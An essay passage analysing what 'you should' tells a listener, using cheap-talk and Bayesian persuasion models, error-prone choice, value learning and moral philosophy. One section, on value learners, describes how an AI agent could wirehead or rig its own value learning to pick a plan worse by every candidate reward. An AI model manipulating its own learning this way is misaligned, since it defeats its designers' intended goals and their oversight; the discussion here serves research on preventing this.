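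3. When the right share is exactly 30%, the adviser would like her to save 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%. Below that point he prefers that she save 15%, and above it he prefers 65%. He has no reason to lie, so she has no reason to doubt him.

Sobel and Crawford proved that under standard assumptions all equilibrium communication takes this form, with the speaker in effect reporting only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum* (2021) corrected some errors in the proof without changing the theorem. The closer the two people's interests, the more Ana can learn. If the adviser's bias were 2 points instead of 10, he could credibly distinguish five intervals. If it were 25 points or more, nothing he said would inform her. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) note that on a single question, cheap talk can inform only if the expert's incentive to exaggerate is not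 too large.

The model also always has an equilibrium in which Ana ignores the adviser and he, knowing this, says whatever he likes. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under further assumptions, both people do better on average in the equilibrium with the most intervals. But the model doesn't guarantee that they will reach that equilibrium, and a listener who has learned to ignore advice may keep ignoring it.

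Silence becomes informative if the adviser can show documents. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of research, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which speakers can withhold information but not lie. If the adviser had a calculation showing that Ana should save most of her bonus, he would have produced it, so when he doesn't, she can infer that the right share is lower.

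Real listeners seem to behave roughly as these models predict. In Chung and Harbaugh's experiment on biased recommendations, listeners partly discounted what the expert told them, and most experts were somewhat reluctant to lie. Disclosing the expert's incentives could improve communication but didn't guarantee unbiased advice.

### The prosecutor and the judge

The adviser can say anything, which limits what Ana will believe. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked what a speaker could achieve if he had to report honestly but could choose what to find out. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants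 are guilty.

If the prosecutor presents nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he orders an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30%. His best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty but also does so for 3/7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

- The evidence points to all 30 guilty defendants and to 30 of the 70 innocent ones.
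- When the judge sees such evidence, the probability of guilt is therefore 30/60, exactly enough for her to convict.
- The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent, and she acquits them.

The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions. She makes no error. Bayes's rule requires only that her beliefs average to the 30% she started with, and they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor gains because beliefs below 1/2 all lead to acquittal. Making her certain that some defendants are innocent loses him no convictions, since she would have acquitted them anyway, and it allows her to be more suspicious of the others.

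The prosecutor's evidence doesn't make the judge right more often, however. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about 70 defendants in 100. With the evidence, she is right about the 40 she acquits and half of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70. A speaker can therefore create a tie. When the evidence points to guilt, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. If she needed slightly more than an even chance of guilt to convict, he would have to accuse slightly fewer innocent people, and the result would be almost the same.

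Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that whatever a speaker can achieve with some report, he can achieve by sending only a "recommended action", which the listener then follows. The laboratory could send the judge "you should convict" or "you should acquit", with no evidence attached, and she would convict the same 60%. So "should" can work purely as information, provided the listener knows when the speaker uses it. If the laboratory wrote "you should convict" about everyone, the judge would learn nothing and acquit them all.

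Later work shows that the 60% figure depends heavily on the assumptions. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, the speaker can sometimes replace the official report with his own message, and the listener can't tell when this has happened. Suppose our prosecutor can do this with one report in five. He can still reach 60% if he orders a more careful investigation, which accuses 2/7 of the innocent instead of 3/7, to make up for the reports he falsifies. But if he can replace more than three reports in seven, then even with a perfect investigation, accusations are false so often that the judge ignores them and convicts nobody.

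Robertson finds that the prosecutor gains even if the judge is far more averse to wrongful convictions than to wrongful acquittals. A judge who needs to be 90% sure of guilt will convict up to 0.3/0.9, or a third, of defendants, slightly more than the 30% she would convict under full disclosure. Robertson adds that the prosecutor must not underestimate her aversion, because if he designs the evidence for a judge who needs to be 50% sure and she needs to be 90% sure, she acquits everyone.

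The prosecutor also has to know how many defendants are guilty. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, imagines a newcomer who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. The share who are guilty could be as low as 20%, if every conviction was borderline and every acquittal certain, or almost 70%, if every conviction was certain and every acquittal borderline.

Ana's bank is in a similar position when it decides what to tell her and when. If it sends "you should save" only in months when its records show no large bill, the message is worth following. If it also sends the message in some emergency months, a rational Ana will keep following it until the false recommendations are frequent enough to make her indifferent. In Sobel and Crawford's model, communication is more informative when the sender's and receiver's interests are closer, but Kamenica and Gentzkow found that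 in their model closer interests can make it less informative.

### What speech can change in someone who errs

None of this requires Ana to make mistakes, but if she does, speech can affect her in more ways. Under the logit rule, a remark can change the beliefs and utilities that determine how much better saving looks than spending, or it can change β. It can also change which options she considers.

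| What changes | A remark that might do it | Could it move a consistent maximiser? |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the world | "I've been through the post, and there's nothing to pay." | Yes |
| Attention | "Don't forget you have a savings account." | No, if she had already considered everything |
| The amount of noise | "Sleep on it before you decide." | No |
| Belief about her own utility function | "You're always glad afterwards when you've saved." | Yes, if she was unsure |
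| The utility function itself | "Saving is what decent people do." | Only by changing what she maximises |
| Social consequences | "I'd be disappointed if you spent it." | Yes, if she cares what the speaker thinks |

One sentence can do several of these things at once, and "you should save" is vague enough to do any of them.

Attention and noise are closest to what cousin_it had in mind, since they matter only to someone who falls short of the ideal. If Ana's errors are trembles and she picks at random one month in five, a reminder that halves her lapses raises her chance of saving from 90% to 95% in ordinary months and lowers it from 10% to 5% in emergencies. But a speaker can also draw attention to only one side. If he reminds Ana of how saving has helped her and leaves out the broken boiler, he makes saving look better in every kind of month.

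Changing the utility function is harder to fit into the model. In the comments on Wei Dai's post, TimS argued that "should" is often a disguised exhortation to adopt a particular utility function, and asked why anyone who hadn't already adopted it should take the exhortation seriously. A consistent maximiser has good reason not to take it seriously, judging by her present utilities. If she came to value saving more, she would save in months when her present utilities favour spending.

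Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, described how words might change someone's values by accident. Suppose a gullible listener believes a false claim that an act is best by her own values. Her belief now conflicts with her values, and she can restore consistency by giving up the belief or changing the values. If she changes her values, the claim about her utility function becomes true.

Social consequences are the easiest item in the table to explain. A third commenter, Viliam_Bur, suggested that speakers use "should" to put social pressure on the listener, whatever their reasons. Richard Kennaway replied that the sentence can do this only through what it means to the two of them, so the pressure can't be the meaning. But a listener who expects disapproval has an ordinary incentive to avoid it, and if Ana would rather not disappoint her friend, spending becomes less attractive. By definition,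 this isn't bare exhortation, but it must be hard to find an exhortation between people who know each other that carries no risk of disapproval.

### Telling correction from pressure

Suppose we see only that Ana saves more often after her friend's remark. Before it, β is 1 and she saves in 73% of ordinary months. The remark might make her more careful, raising β to 1.5, or it might add 0.5 to the value of saving, perhaps through guilt or a wish to please. Either way, β times the difference in utility rises from 1 to 1.5, and she saves in 82% of ordinary months. No amount of data from ordinary months can tell us which explanation is right.

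In an emergency, the difference is −1. More care multiplies it by 1.5, while the added value reduces it to −0.5:

| | Saves in an ordinary month | Saves in an emergency month |
|---|---|---|
| Before the remark (β = 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Less error (β = 1.5) | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Saving worth 0.5 more | 0.82 | 0.38 |

This gives a general test, which is to look at someone's choices both when the recommended act is best for her and when it isn't. If the words corrected an error, she will choose the act more often in the first situation and less often in the second, whereas if they put pressure on her, she will choose it more often in both.

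If half of all months are emergencies, Ana's average utility before the remark is 1.73. Less error raises it to 1.82, while pressure lowers it to 1.72, because she loses more in emergencies than she gains in ordinary months. Pressure helps her on balance if more than about 56% of months are ordinary, though never as much as the same shift produced by added care. A bank that knows most of its customers should save could therefore do some good overall by nagging all of them, but those with broken boilers would be worse off.

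Most remarks probably do a bit of both, and with data from both kinds of month we can estimate how much of each. Let s be the value the remark adds to saving. The natural logarithm of Ana's odds of saving is β(1 + s) in an ordinary month and β(−1 + s) in an emergency. Suppose that after the remark she saves in 85% of ordinary months and, as before, in 27% of emergencies. The logarithms are then 1.73 and −0.99. Half their difference gives β = 1.36, and half their sum, divided by β, gives s = 0.27. Her saving rate in emergencies is unchanged because she has become both more careful, which lowers it, and keener on saving, which raises it by the same amount.

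The test assumes that Ana knows what kind of month it is and that the remark doesn't change her mind about this. It also requires knowing which act is better for her in each situation, which an economist who studies only her choices is trying to find out.

It also works only for errors that scatter in both directions. Suppose Ana has present bias and counts later payoffs at 0.4 of their value. At β = 1 she saves in 45% of ordinary months and 17% of emergencies. If a friend talks her out of the bias completely, the figures rise to 73% and 27%. An increase in both looks like pressure, even though she now gives both payoffs their full value. To recognise this as a correction, we need separate evidence of the bias, such as the plans she makes a month ahead.

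### Not knowing one's own utility function

TimS's question was why anyone should heed an exhortation to adopt a utility function. cousin_it replied that one could try to model agents that respond to such exhortations, and suggested that they might be uncertain about their own utility function, as in a paper by Daniel Dewey. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, was writing about artificial agents. An agent built by reinforcement learning aims to maximise the reward it receives, which isn't what its designers want for its own sake. Dewey proposed building "value learners" instead. Such an agent starts out not knowing which utility function it should maximise, and its designers specify what counts as evidence about that. It then weighs the candidates by their probability:

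value(act) = P(U₁ | evidence) × U₁(act) + P(U₂ | evidence) × U₂(act) + …

This is the formula for expected utility with possible utility functions in place of possible states of the world. The idea is older than Dewey's paper. In the 1970s, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot modelled people who learn about their own values by Bayes's rule, and called this "adaptive utility".

Apply this to Ana. She makes no errors and knows all the relevant facts about her finances, but she isn't sure how much she cares about having money later. She gives 20% to a utility function on which saving is better by 3 and 80% to one on which it is worse by 1. The expected difference is

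0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2

so she spends. Now a friend who knows her well says "you should save". Ana thinks he would say this with probability 0.8 if the first utility function were hers and 0.4 if the second were. By Bayes's rule,

P(first | "you should save") = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 1/3

The expected difference is now 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = +0.33, so she saves. She changed her choice because someone told her what she should do, even though she chooses without error.

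This means cousin_it's original argument has to change. A consistent maximiser may not yet believe that an act raises her utility, even when she knows everything about the world outside her. We could insist that the friend's remark wasn't a bare exhortation, because it informed her about her own values. That saves the claim that bare exhortation can't move a consistent maximiser, but makes it much less interesting, since many everyday uses of "should" may carry this kind of information. The stronger claim, that "should" gets murkier the further we are from the ideal, fails. Two people can be equally free of error and still respond quite differently to the same words, because one of them is less sure what she wants.

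The effect of the advice on Ana depends on the ratio of 0.8 to 0.4, and any ratio above 4 to 3 would have been enough to make her save. If she learned that her friend tells everyone to save, the ratio would fall to 1 and his advice would have no effect. Hearing it from him again shouldn't affect her further, but hearing it from a second friend who judged independently would raise the probability to 1/2. Pressure, which works by making saving more attractive or spending more awkward, needn't depend on any of this. So one way to test whether Ana is learning about her values is to tell her how readily her friend gives this advice and see whether she still follows it.

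Ana can't expect the friend to shift her estimate in any particular direction. If he says nothing, the probability of the first utility function falls to 1/13 and the expected difference falls to −0.69. Weighted by how likely he is to speak or stay silent, the two expected differences average −0.2, where she started. She is still better off listening, because his advice is worth 0.48 × 0.33 = 0.16 to her compared with always spending. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under broad conditions, free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, and the same reasoning applies here.

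### What counts as evidence about values

Dewey's agent depends entirely on the rule that connects evidence to utility functions. Ana used a sensible rule, asking how likely her friend was to say what he said under each candidate utility function. If she had treated confidence or volume as evidence, she would still have been a consistent maximiser by Dewey's formula, but anyone with a loud voice could have controlled her.

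An agent might also interfere with the evidence. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that learning about values differs from learning facts, because the learner already has some values, which affect how willing it is to acquire new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the process. *Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong explanation of Dewey's model, notes that the agent has to judge an act by the utility function it will have afterwards. According to the post, the agent still can't gain by physically tampering with its goals to make them easy to satisfy, because the designers fix in advance which experiences count as evidence for which utility function.

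But the agent may still be able to choose its experiences. Suppose Ana can steer the conversation with her friend so that she ends up believing whatever she likes about her values. If she lets it run its course, she will accept utility function B, and her month will be worth 5 by A's standard and 3 by B's. If she makes the effort to steer it, she will accept A, and the month will be worth 4 by A's standard and 2 by B's. An agent that judges each plan by the utility function it ends up with compares 3 with 4 and steers the conversation, although this is worse by both standards. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online (2020)* proves that agents which can rig their own learning in this way may choose a plan that is certain to be worse by every candidate reward function. Armstrong, more hopefully, finds that the problem has a complete solution for agents that hold probabilities over utility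 functions, provided they cannot gain by deliberately shifting those probabilities.

For a person, the evidence presumably includes her own feelings. People say that they thought they wanted to be a lawyer and then hated it, or that they spent years pursuing a goal they now think was their parents'. People who say such things assume that they can be wrong about their values and can learn about them from pleasure and disappointment. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning (2016)* gives a formal version for artificial agents. The agent uses reward to learn the true utility function instead of trying to maximise reward. In the simplest case, it discards every candidate utility function that is inconsistent with the reward it received and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The paper also allows for misleading rewards, so the agent has to consider where a reward came from.

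Suppose Ana feels a pang whenever she moves money into savings. Perhaps she doesn't value saving, or perhaps she grew up in a house where cash ran out and still hates to see her balance drop. Say that each explanation has a prior probability of 1/2, that they are independent, and that the pang occurs whenever at least one of them is true and never otherwise. Feeling the pang raises the probability that she doesn't value saving to 2/3. If her sister then reminds her how their mother used to count coins, and Ana is sure that this explains the feeling, the probability goes back to 1/2. Statisticians call this "explaining away". Her sister has changed what Ana believes about her own values, and may change what she does, without saying anything about what she should do.

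This account assumes that Ana already has values she can learn about. But values can change. Someone who loved parties at twenty and avoids them at forty has probably changed her tastes, not discovered that she never liked parties. It may also be unclear which feelings count. Two people with identical feelings could disagree about whether a pang distorts or expresses their values, and no further observation would settle it. One reply is that people reason as if they had values to discover, and that this explains their behaviour whether or not the values exist. That is enough to predict how Ana will respond to her friend, but not to say that he informed her. If nothing makes one of the two utility functions hers, her 20% and 80% aren't probabilities of anything, and her friend may have created the preference he seemed to be describing.

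### Refining what one wants

In Dewey's model, the candidate utility functions are given from the start. Often, though, a person hasn't yet thought of the distinctions that matter to her. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both want it. At first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. When they think or talk it over, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that suits both better than the split they had in mind.

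London and Mohseni call this value refinement. The agent takes an act, such as "divide the orange", and splits it into more specific versions that she hadn't distinguished before. They prove that refining the act that currently looks best has strictly positive expected value, given three conditions:

- Her present valuation of the act equals what she expects to think of it after refining it. She doesn't already suspect that she is overrating or underrating it.
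- She thinks it possible that the specific versions will differ in value.
- Refining costs nothing.

To prove this, let u₁ and u₂ be the values of the two versions, and let q be the probability that she does the first version if she does the act. Before refining, she values the act at the average she expects, E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]. Afterwards she can choose the better version, worth max(u₁, u₂). The larger of two different numbers always exceeds their average, so she expects to gain.

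Suppose Ana values saving at 2. A friend asks what she would be saving for, and she realises that the money could go into a reserve or towards a trip to see her sister. At first, she expects one of these to be worth 3 to her and the other 1, but doesn't know which. If she saved without thinking it through, she could end up with either, for an average of 2. Thinking it through lets her choose the one worth 3. London and Mohseni show that when thinking takes effort and each new distinction adds less value than the last, she should keep drawing distinctions as long as the next one is worth the effort.

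They conclude that rational choice has two stages, "refine, then maximize", and that an agent who goes straight to the second does worse than she could. That would give a consistent maximiser a reason to heed at least one kind of exhortation, to think about what she wants before she acts. But the theorem doesn't support any advice about which act to take. The gain comes from having more options to choose between, so the same inequality would hold for a diner who learns that "soup" on the menu means either tomato or leek. She gains only if she can pick the one she prefers. If Ana's bank decides where her savings go, knowing that she would rather visit her sister doesn't help her this month.

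In London and Mohseni's model, refinement only spells out commitments that the agent already endorses, and they insist that this isn't a change of preferences. They also recall a distinction that John Dewey (not the author of the value-learning paper) and James Tufts drew in 1936, between people who fail to act on their judgement, who need strength of will, and people who don't know how to reconcile their values, who need reflection. If Ana has already decided to save but keeps failing to, a reminder at the end of the month may be all she needs. If she hasn't made up her mind, the same reminder can only hurry her, and she would get more from a friend who asked what the money was for.

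## Saying what "you should" tells the listener

When a friend tells Ana that she should save, she can ask him why, or answer "no, I shouldn't". Neither reply would make sense if he had merely nudged her towards the bank, so he seems to have made a claim that could be right or wrong. cousin_it's translation, "action A increases the value of utility function U", makes the claim specific, but anyone who uses it still has to decide whose utility function U is and what counts as increasing it.

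### Translating "should" into utility

Suppose the criminal tells an honest accountant that they should kill the police informer. If U is the gang's utility function, the accountant can agree that the killing would increase it and still call the police. If U is the accountant's own utility function, the claim is false, so neither reading gives the accountant a reason to help.

Two commenters on Wei Dai's post had the same difficulty when discussing Newcomb's problem. Shmi took "you should one-box" to be short for "you should one-box if you value money". TheOtherDave asked how that differed from "one-boxing maximises expected money", and Shmi answered that the second statement describes possible worlds and isn't a call to action. TheOtherDave replied that, in that case, the original could just as well mean "you should value money and therefore one-box". Shmi conceded that either reading was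 possible.

TheOtherDave's view was that "you should X" means roughly "X!" and asserts nothing, so looking for a hidden "if" is like asking what "it" refers to in "it is raining". This explains why "you should" urges action, but "should" also appears where a command can't. Ana can ask "should I save?", and her friend can say in April that she should have saved in March. He can also say "if you should save, you should open an account", which doesn't tell her to save. If she later decides that she should save, she can conclude that she should open an account, but only if "should save" means the same thing both times. The philosopher Peter Geach raised this objection in the 1960s to theories that moral sentences assert nothing. cousin_it's translation avoids the objection, because "saving increases the value of U" makes sense after an "if".

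Wei Dai objected to the translation on different grounds. There is no agreed way to write "A increases the value of U" as mathematics, and in Newcomb's problem the candidates disagree. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the chooser cares only about money. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence of what the predictor did:

EU(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

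EU(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can bring about. By the time of the choice, the closed box is either full or empty. If q is the probability that it is full,

EU(one box) = q × $1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two people can agree about the utility function U and all the facts, and still disagree about which act increases the value of U. One of them might then say "we should express 'A increases the value of U' as formula X". That is a sensible remark, but if "we should do A" means "A increases the value of U", the remark becomes "expressing it as formula X increases the value of U". This seems to mean something else, and it relies on the phrase in dispute.

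A commenter called Pentashagon replied that the remark makes sense as a recommendation of a decision theory. A formula affects utility only through the acts it selects, so we should pick the one that leads to the most utility. This works as long as the candidate theories agree about what leads to what. Before the predictor has acted, under both theories it is better to become someone who will use the evidential formula, because the predictor will then fill the box. Once the predictor has acted, causal decision theory implies that anyone who adopts the evidential formula gives up $1,000. cousin_it asked jokingly whether they now had to model their desire for a mathematical model, and didn't yet see how that would be better than working on the problem directly.

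None of this affects Ana, since her choice isn't evidence about a prediction, and saving is her best choice under both formulas in an ordinary month. But the objection shows that the translation can't capture everything people mean by "should". Wei Dai also saw a practical danger in replacing the word too early. If everyone had agreed that "should" meant "is the best choice under causal decision theory", "you should one-box" would have been false by definition, and nobody could have had the discussion that led to newer theories on which it is true.

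### A shared, motivating standard

Wei Dai's own account is that "should" usually means better by a standard that speaker and listener share and that motivates them. This account can handle the dispute over Newcomb's problem, because the standard may be a procedure for judging acts, and people can share a procedure without knowing what it will lead them to conclude. Wei Dai gives "doing philosophy" as an example from personal practice, but admits to not knowing exactly what philosophy is. Two philosophers who disagree about how many boxes to take can both follow that procedure, and each can hope that it will persuade the other.

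The account also separates two kinds of disagreement. Suppose Ana's friend says she should save and her brother says she should spend. If both are asking what will make her happiest over the next ten years, they disagree about whether saving would do that, and her budget might settle it. If her brother cares only about this weekend, her budget won't settle it. Wei Dai mentions religious extremists who learned a rigid moral code from parents or teachers and aren't open to philosophical argument. A philosopher who tells them what they should do has no shared procedure to appeal to.

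One commenter tested the account by imagining someone who says that we should adopt enriched uranium as a currency, but that nobody else shares the standards behind this opinion. This sounds eccentric but intelligible. If "should" meant "better by a shared standard", it would sound contradictory, like "this is our custom, but no one does it that way". A commenter called CoffeeStain suggested that the speaker is appealing to some more basic standard that others do share, such as a wish for stable money. That may often be true, but we can understand the sentence without assuming it.

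So the shared standard is probably more like an assumption that listeners make unless the speaker says otherwise than part of what "should" means. When Ana's friend says "you should save", she takes him to be judging by something she cares about, and she would be surprised if he added "by my standards, not yours". Wei Dai's "usually" is compatible with this, as is the suggestion that speakers occasionally use "should" to teach a standard. A parent who tells a small child "you should share your toys" speaks as if the child already cared about fairness, and perhaps the child comes to care partly because adults talk this way.

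Another commenter wondered whether other languages use one word for all three of Wei Dai's examples, or whether this is an accident of English. Viliam_Bur reported that Slovak and Esperanto probably do, and argued that social pressure is the essence of "should", whatever the justification. On this view, someone who says "I should" is applying the same pressure to herself. Richard Kennaway replied that the pressure has to work through meaning, which seems right. A frown can also put pressure on Ana, but she can't contradict it. If her friend says "you should save" and she tells him that the boiler has failed, he has to withdraw the claim or defend it, even if he still wants her to save.

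### "Ought" and the possibility of error

cousin_it thought that "should" has work to do only because people fall short of being consistent maximisers. Immanuel Kant had a similar thought in 1785. As Kant wrote in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, better known today as the *Groundwork*, a perfectly good will would be subject to the same moral laws as anyone else, but the laws wouldn't oblige it to act, because by its nature it already wills what they require. So no imperatives hold for it, and "ought is here out of place". A consistent maximiser who knows that saving is best needs no telling for much the same reason.

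In Kant's account, a perfect will has no obligations, but the moral law is as true for it as for everyone else. Similarly, "saving increases the value of U" is true of a consistent maximiser in an ordinary month, and it means the same thing as when we say it of someone who often slips, but there is no point in telling her. cousin_it inferred that the *meaning* of "should" is murky to the extent that we differ from maximisers, but the argument supports only a conclusion about when saying it is useful. Kant's standard is much more demanding than consistent maximisation, though, because the gang could maximise its own utility function perfectly and still be far from having a good will.

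Christine Korsgaard makes the stronger claim that a principle can guide people only if they could violate it. *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (Korsgaard, 2008; first published in 1997) asks why anyone ought to follow the principle of taking the means to her ends. Korsgaard objects that philosophers in the tradition of David Hume, who base reasons on desires, can't explain how this principle guides us. If what a person wants most is whatever she ends up pursuing, then anything she does counts as following the principle, and she can't violate it.

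A story that Hubin (2001) borrows from *The Little Prince* in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* illustrates the objection. A king who can't bear disobedience commands only what will happen anyway. When the prince asks him for a sunset, he consults an almanac and promises to command one at about twenty to eight. "Maximise your utility" is the same sort of command if Ana's utility function merely summarises her choices. The economist Amartya Sen observed that on this definition people can hardly fail to maximise, unless they are inconsistent. Hubin argues that they can't fail even then. He imagines Arnold, who pays a dollar each time he changes rooms at a spa, and goes from the Jacuzzi to the sauna, then to the pool, and back to the Jacuzzi. Arnold ends up where he started, three dollars poorer, as someone with circular preferences would. But we don't call him irrational,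 because he wanted some time in each room. We can't tell the two cases apart from behaviour alone.

Hubin answers Korsgaard by dropping the definition but keeping the link between reasons and desires. His example is Amelia, who regularly says things that provoke fights with her overbearing mother, though she doesn't want to fight. What she does therefore differs from her ends. What she tries to do also differs from them, because she decides to keep the peace in the hope that her mother will become less overbearing, when only standing up to her mother would help. Telling Amelia "you should stand up to her" corrects her by her own ends, as telling Ana "you should have saved" does.

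Korsgaard anticipated this move. She argued that if we distinguish what a person really wants from what she is going to do, we have to say why she ought to pursue what she really wants, and a rule about taking means to ends doesn't explain this. Hubin replies that the demand adds nothing new, because followers of Hume already hold that reasons come from a person's own ends. They disagree about whether that thesis needs support from a further principle. The same problem arises when anyone uses the model of people as maximisers with error to criticise. When we call Ana's spending an error, we assume that her utility function has more authority than her impulse. cousin_it doesn't need that assumption to predict which words will influence her.

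A norm may also be able to guide someone who can't break it. Hubin cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told subjects to give electric shocks to a person who was secretly an actor. A subject who refused because he didn't want to hurt an innocent person was guided by a norm against doing so, even though the shocks were fake and he couldn't have hurt anyone. Similarly, if Ana's bank has frozen her card without telling her, she can't spend this month, but she can still decide to save because she thinks she should. Hubin thinks the king's commands fail to guide because the king fits them to what his subjects would do anyway.

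The philosopher Stephen Finlay accepts Korsgaard's test but uses it against her. In *Against All Reason?*, he argues that a norm of reason requiring us to take the means to our ends would have to be one we could violate and could reasonably be expected to follow. He finds versions that meet one condition or the other, but none that meets both. If he is right, Ana can still learn from "you should save" that saving serves her ends, but no further law of reason supports the advice.

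In 2004 Douglas Lavin questioned how much error the idea of a norm really requires. Fix, in *The Error Condition*, sets out the readings that Lavin distinguished:

- On the *logical* reading, a principle applies to an agent only if some kind of action would violate it. The agent need not be able to perform that action.
- On the *weak imperatival* reading, the agent must also be able to perform it, but the cause could be a false belief. Ana might spend because she misread a letter and thinks the boiler is broken.
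- On the *strong imperatival* reading, she must be able to go wrong in acting, and not just in what she believes. Ana might know that the month is ordinary and spend anyway.

Lavin took Korsgaard to hold the strong reading and rejected it, partly because it rules out a perfectly rational agent, one whose will leads only to correct actions, and not by luck. On the logical reading, such an agent is still subject to principles. A consistent maximiser passes the logical test because spending in an ordinary month would violate "maximise your utility", even though she never does it. So "she should save" can be true of her on the logical reading, whereas on the strong reading "should" would not apply to her at all. cousin_it's argument is compatible with either reading, because it requires only that telling her is pointless.

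Fix thinks all these readings wrongly treat breaking a principle as one more thing agents have the power to do. If following and breaking were both exercises of the capacity to act, he argues, the principle behind that capacity would have to be either "do A or don't", which nobody can break, or "do A and don't", which nobody can follow. He compares error to tripping. Only something that can walk can trip, but tripping isn't another skill walkers have. Even a perfectly skilled walker can fall if a tornado hits her, so perfection doesn't rule out error.

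This fits the maximiser-plus-error model quite well, at least for some kinds of error. Like trips, trembles and random noise interfere with the pursuit of utility without serving any other goal. Present bias is harder to describe this way, because it always pushes Ana towards spending, and she may plan carefully how to spend. To an observer, that can look exactly like a second set of preferences.

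### Heeding a standard one does not hold

Suppose Ana doesn't care about having money when she is old. She knows that spending is best by her own utilities. Her friend tells her she should save, judging by a standard that gives old age a lot of weight. TimS's question was why she should pay any attention. cousin_it suggested that she might be unsure which utility function is hers, but in this case she is sure. Several philosophers have proposed accounts of moral language that bear on this harder case.

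Charles Stevenson argued in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) that people use ethical judgements mainly to influence each other's attitudes. Through long use, ethical words have come to tend to arouse feelings, and he called this tendency their emotive meaning. In *Ethics and Language* (1944) he offered a rough model on which "he ought to do this" means "I disapprove of his leaving this undone; do so as well". On this model, the friend is inviting Ana to share his disapproval of spending, and the word "should" passes some of that feeling on to her. She may come to value saving more even though he has given her no reason to.

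Stevenson's account explains how "should" can move someone who rejects the standard it appeals to. In the model, the word changes her utilities, so we would expect her to save more in emergencies as well as in ordinary months. But "should" is milder than "wicked" or "shameful", and it is hard to believe that "you should one-box" persuades anyone by its emotional charge. It is also hard, on this account, to separate a good argument from an effective tone of voice, since both may change an attitude. Stevenson could reply that attitudes usually depend on beliefs, so evidence is often the best way to change them. Even then, argument would be better than tone of voice only in being more effective.

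R. M. Hare objected in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that telling someone to do something is different from getting him to do it. Once Ana understands her friend, he has told her to save, whatever she does next. He could get her to save by hiding her card or flattering her. Hare thought that "should" belongs with telling, because it answers the question "what shall I do?" and presupposes a listener who can accept or reject the answer. His distinction usefully corrects cousin_it, who described words as manipulating an imperfect mechanism. Some exhortations do that, but Ana's friend may have told her clearly what she should do even if she is unmoved.

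The distinction alone doesn't explain why Ana should listen. Hare's fuller answer depends on his view that "should" is universal, meaning that anyone who says Ana should save is committed to saying the same of everyone in a relevantly similar position. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he imagines a man, B, who can have his debtor A put in prison. B is tempted to say that he ought to do so. But B owes money to C, and if B's situation is relevantly like A's, B has to agree that C ought to put him in prison too. B doesn't want that, so he has a reason to give up the judgement even if he never cared about A.

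This argument can apply to people who don't share the speaker's standard, because it starts from what they want for themselves. It helps less with Ana. Her friend has to accept that he should save if he is ever in her position, and she can fairly ask whether he accepts that. But if she is happy for everyone like her to be poor at seventy, her view is consistent. A listener who makes no judgements about what anyone ought to do can also avoid the argument. If it does change someone's mind, it does so by showing that two of her judgements conflict, not by giving her a new standard.

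Bernard Williams denied that a standard Ana doesn't hold could give her a reason. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from motives she already has. A man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink from a bottle of petrol that he mistakes for gin, because correcting his belief would remove his motive. Deliberation, for Williams, can include imagining what an outcome would be like, and the motives it starts from include loyalties and emotional habits as well as desires. If Ana pictures asking her sister for rent money at seventy, she may find that she cares after all. If no such reflection would move her, then on Williams's view her friend can call her reckless, but he is wrong to say that she has a reason to save.

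In a later essay, *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* (1989), Williams described how such a claim might nevertheless become true. Blaming someone for not doing something means treating her as if she had a reason to do it. She may have had none, but being treated this way can give her one if she wants the respect of people she respects. Suppose a friend Ana admires tells her, with some disappointment, that she should have saved. She doesn't care about old age, but she wants to be someone he could think well of, and that gives her a reason to save next month.

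Ana could respond to blame this way without making any errors, as long as her utilities include the respect of people she admires. Blame should work less well when it comes from a bank's automatic message or from someone she despises. Her response is hard to distinguish from ordinary fear of disapproval, but we could check whether she still saves when her friend will never find out, since someone who only wants to avoid an awkward conversation has no reason to save in secret.

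Finlay, in *Confusion of Tongues* (2014), explains the pressure by what the speaker leaves out. In his view, every "ought" is relative to an end. "You ought to save" means roughly that saving is the most likely way to bring about some end, which speakers often don't mention. We usually leave out what everyone in the conversation takes for granted, as when we say "it's raining" without adding where. So when Ana's friend leaves out the end, he talks as though the two of them already agreed on it. She can go along with that, which people often find easier, or she can stop the conversation to say that she doesn't care about old age.

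This explains why the remark about uranium currency makes sense. The speaker begins as if everyone shared the end and then admits that nobody does. If the pressure comes from leaving the end unstated, "you should save if you want to be comfortable at seventy" should also put less pressure on Ana than "you should save". A bank could test this by sending each message to half of its customers, though it would have to allow for the longer message, which may also remind people of something they want.

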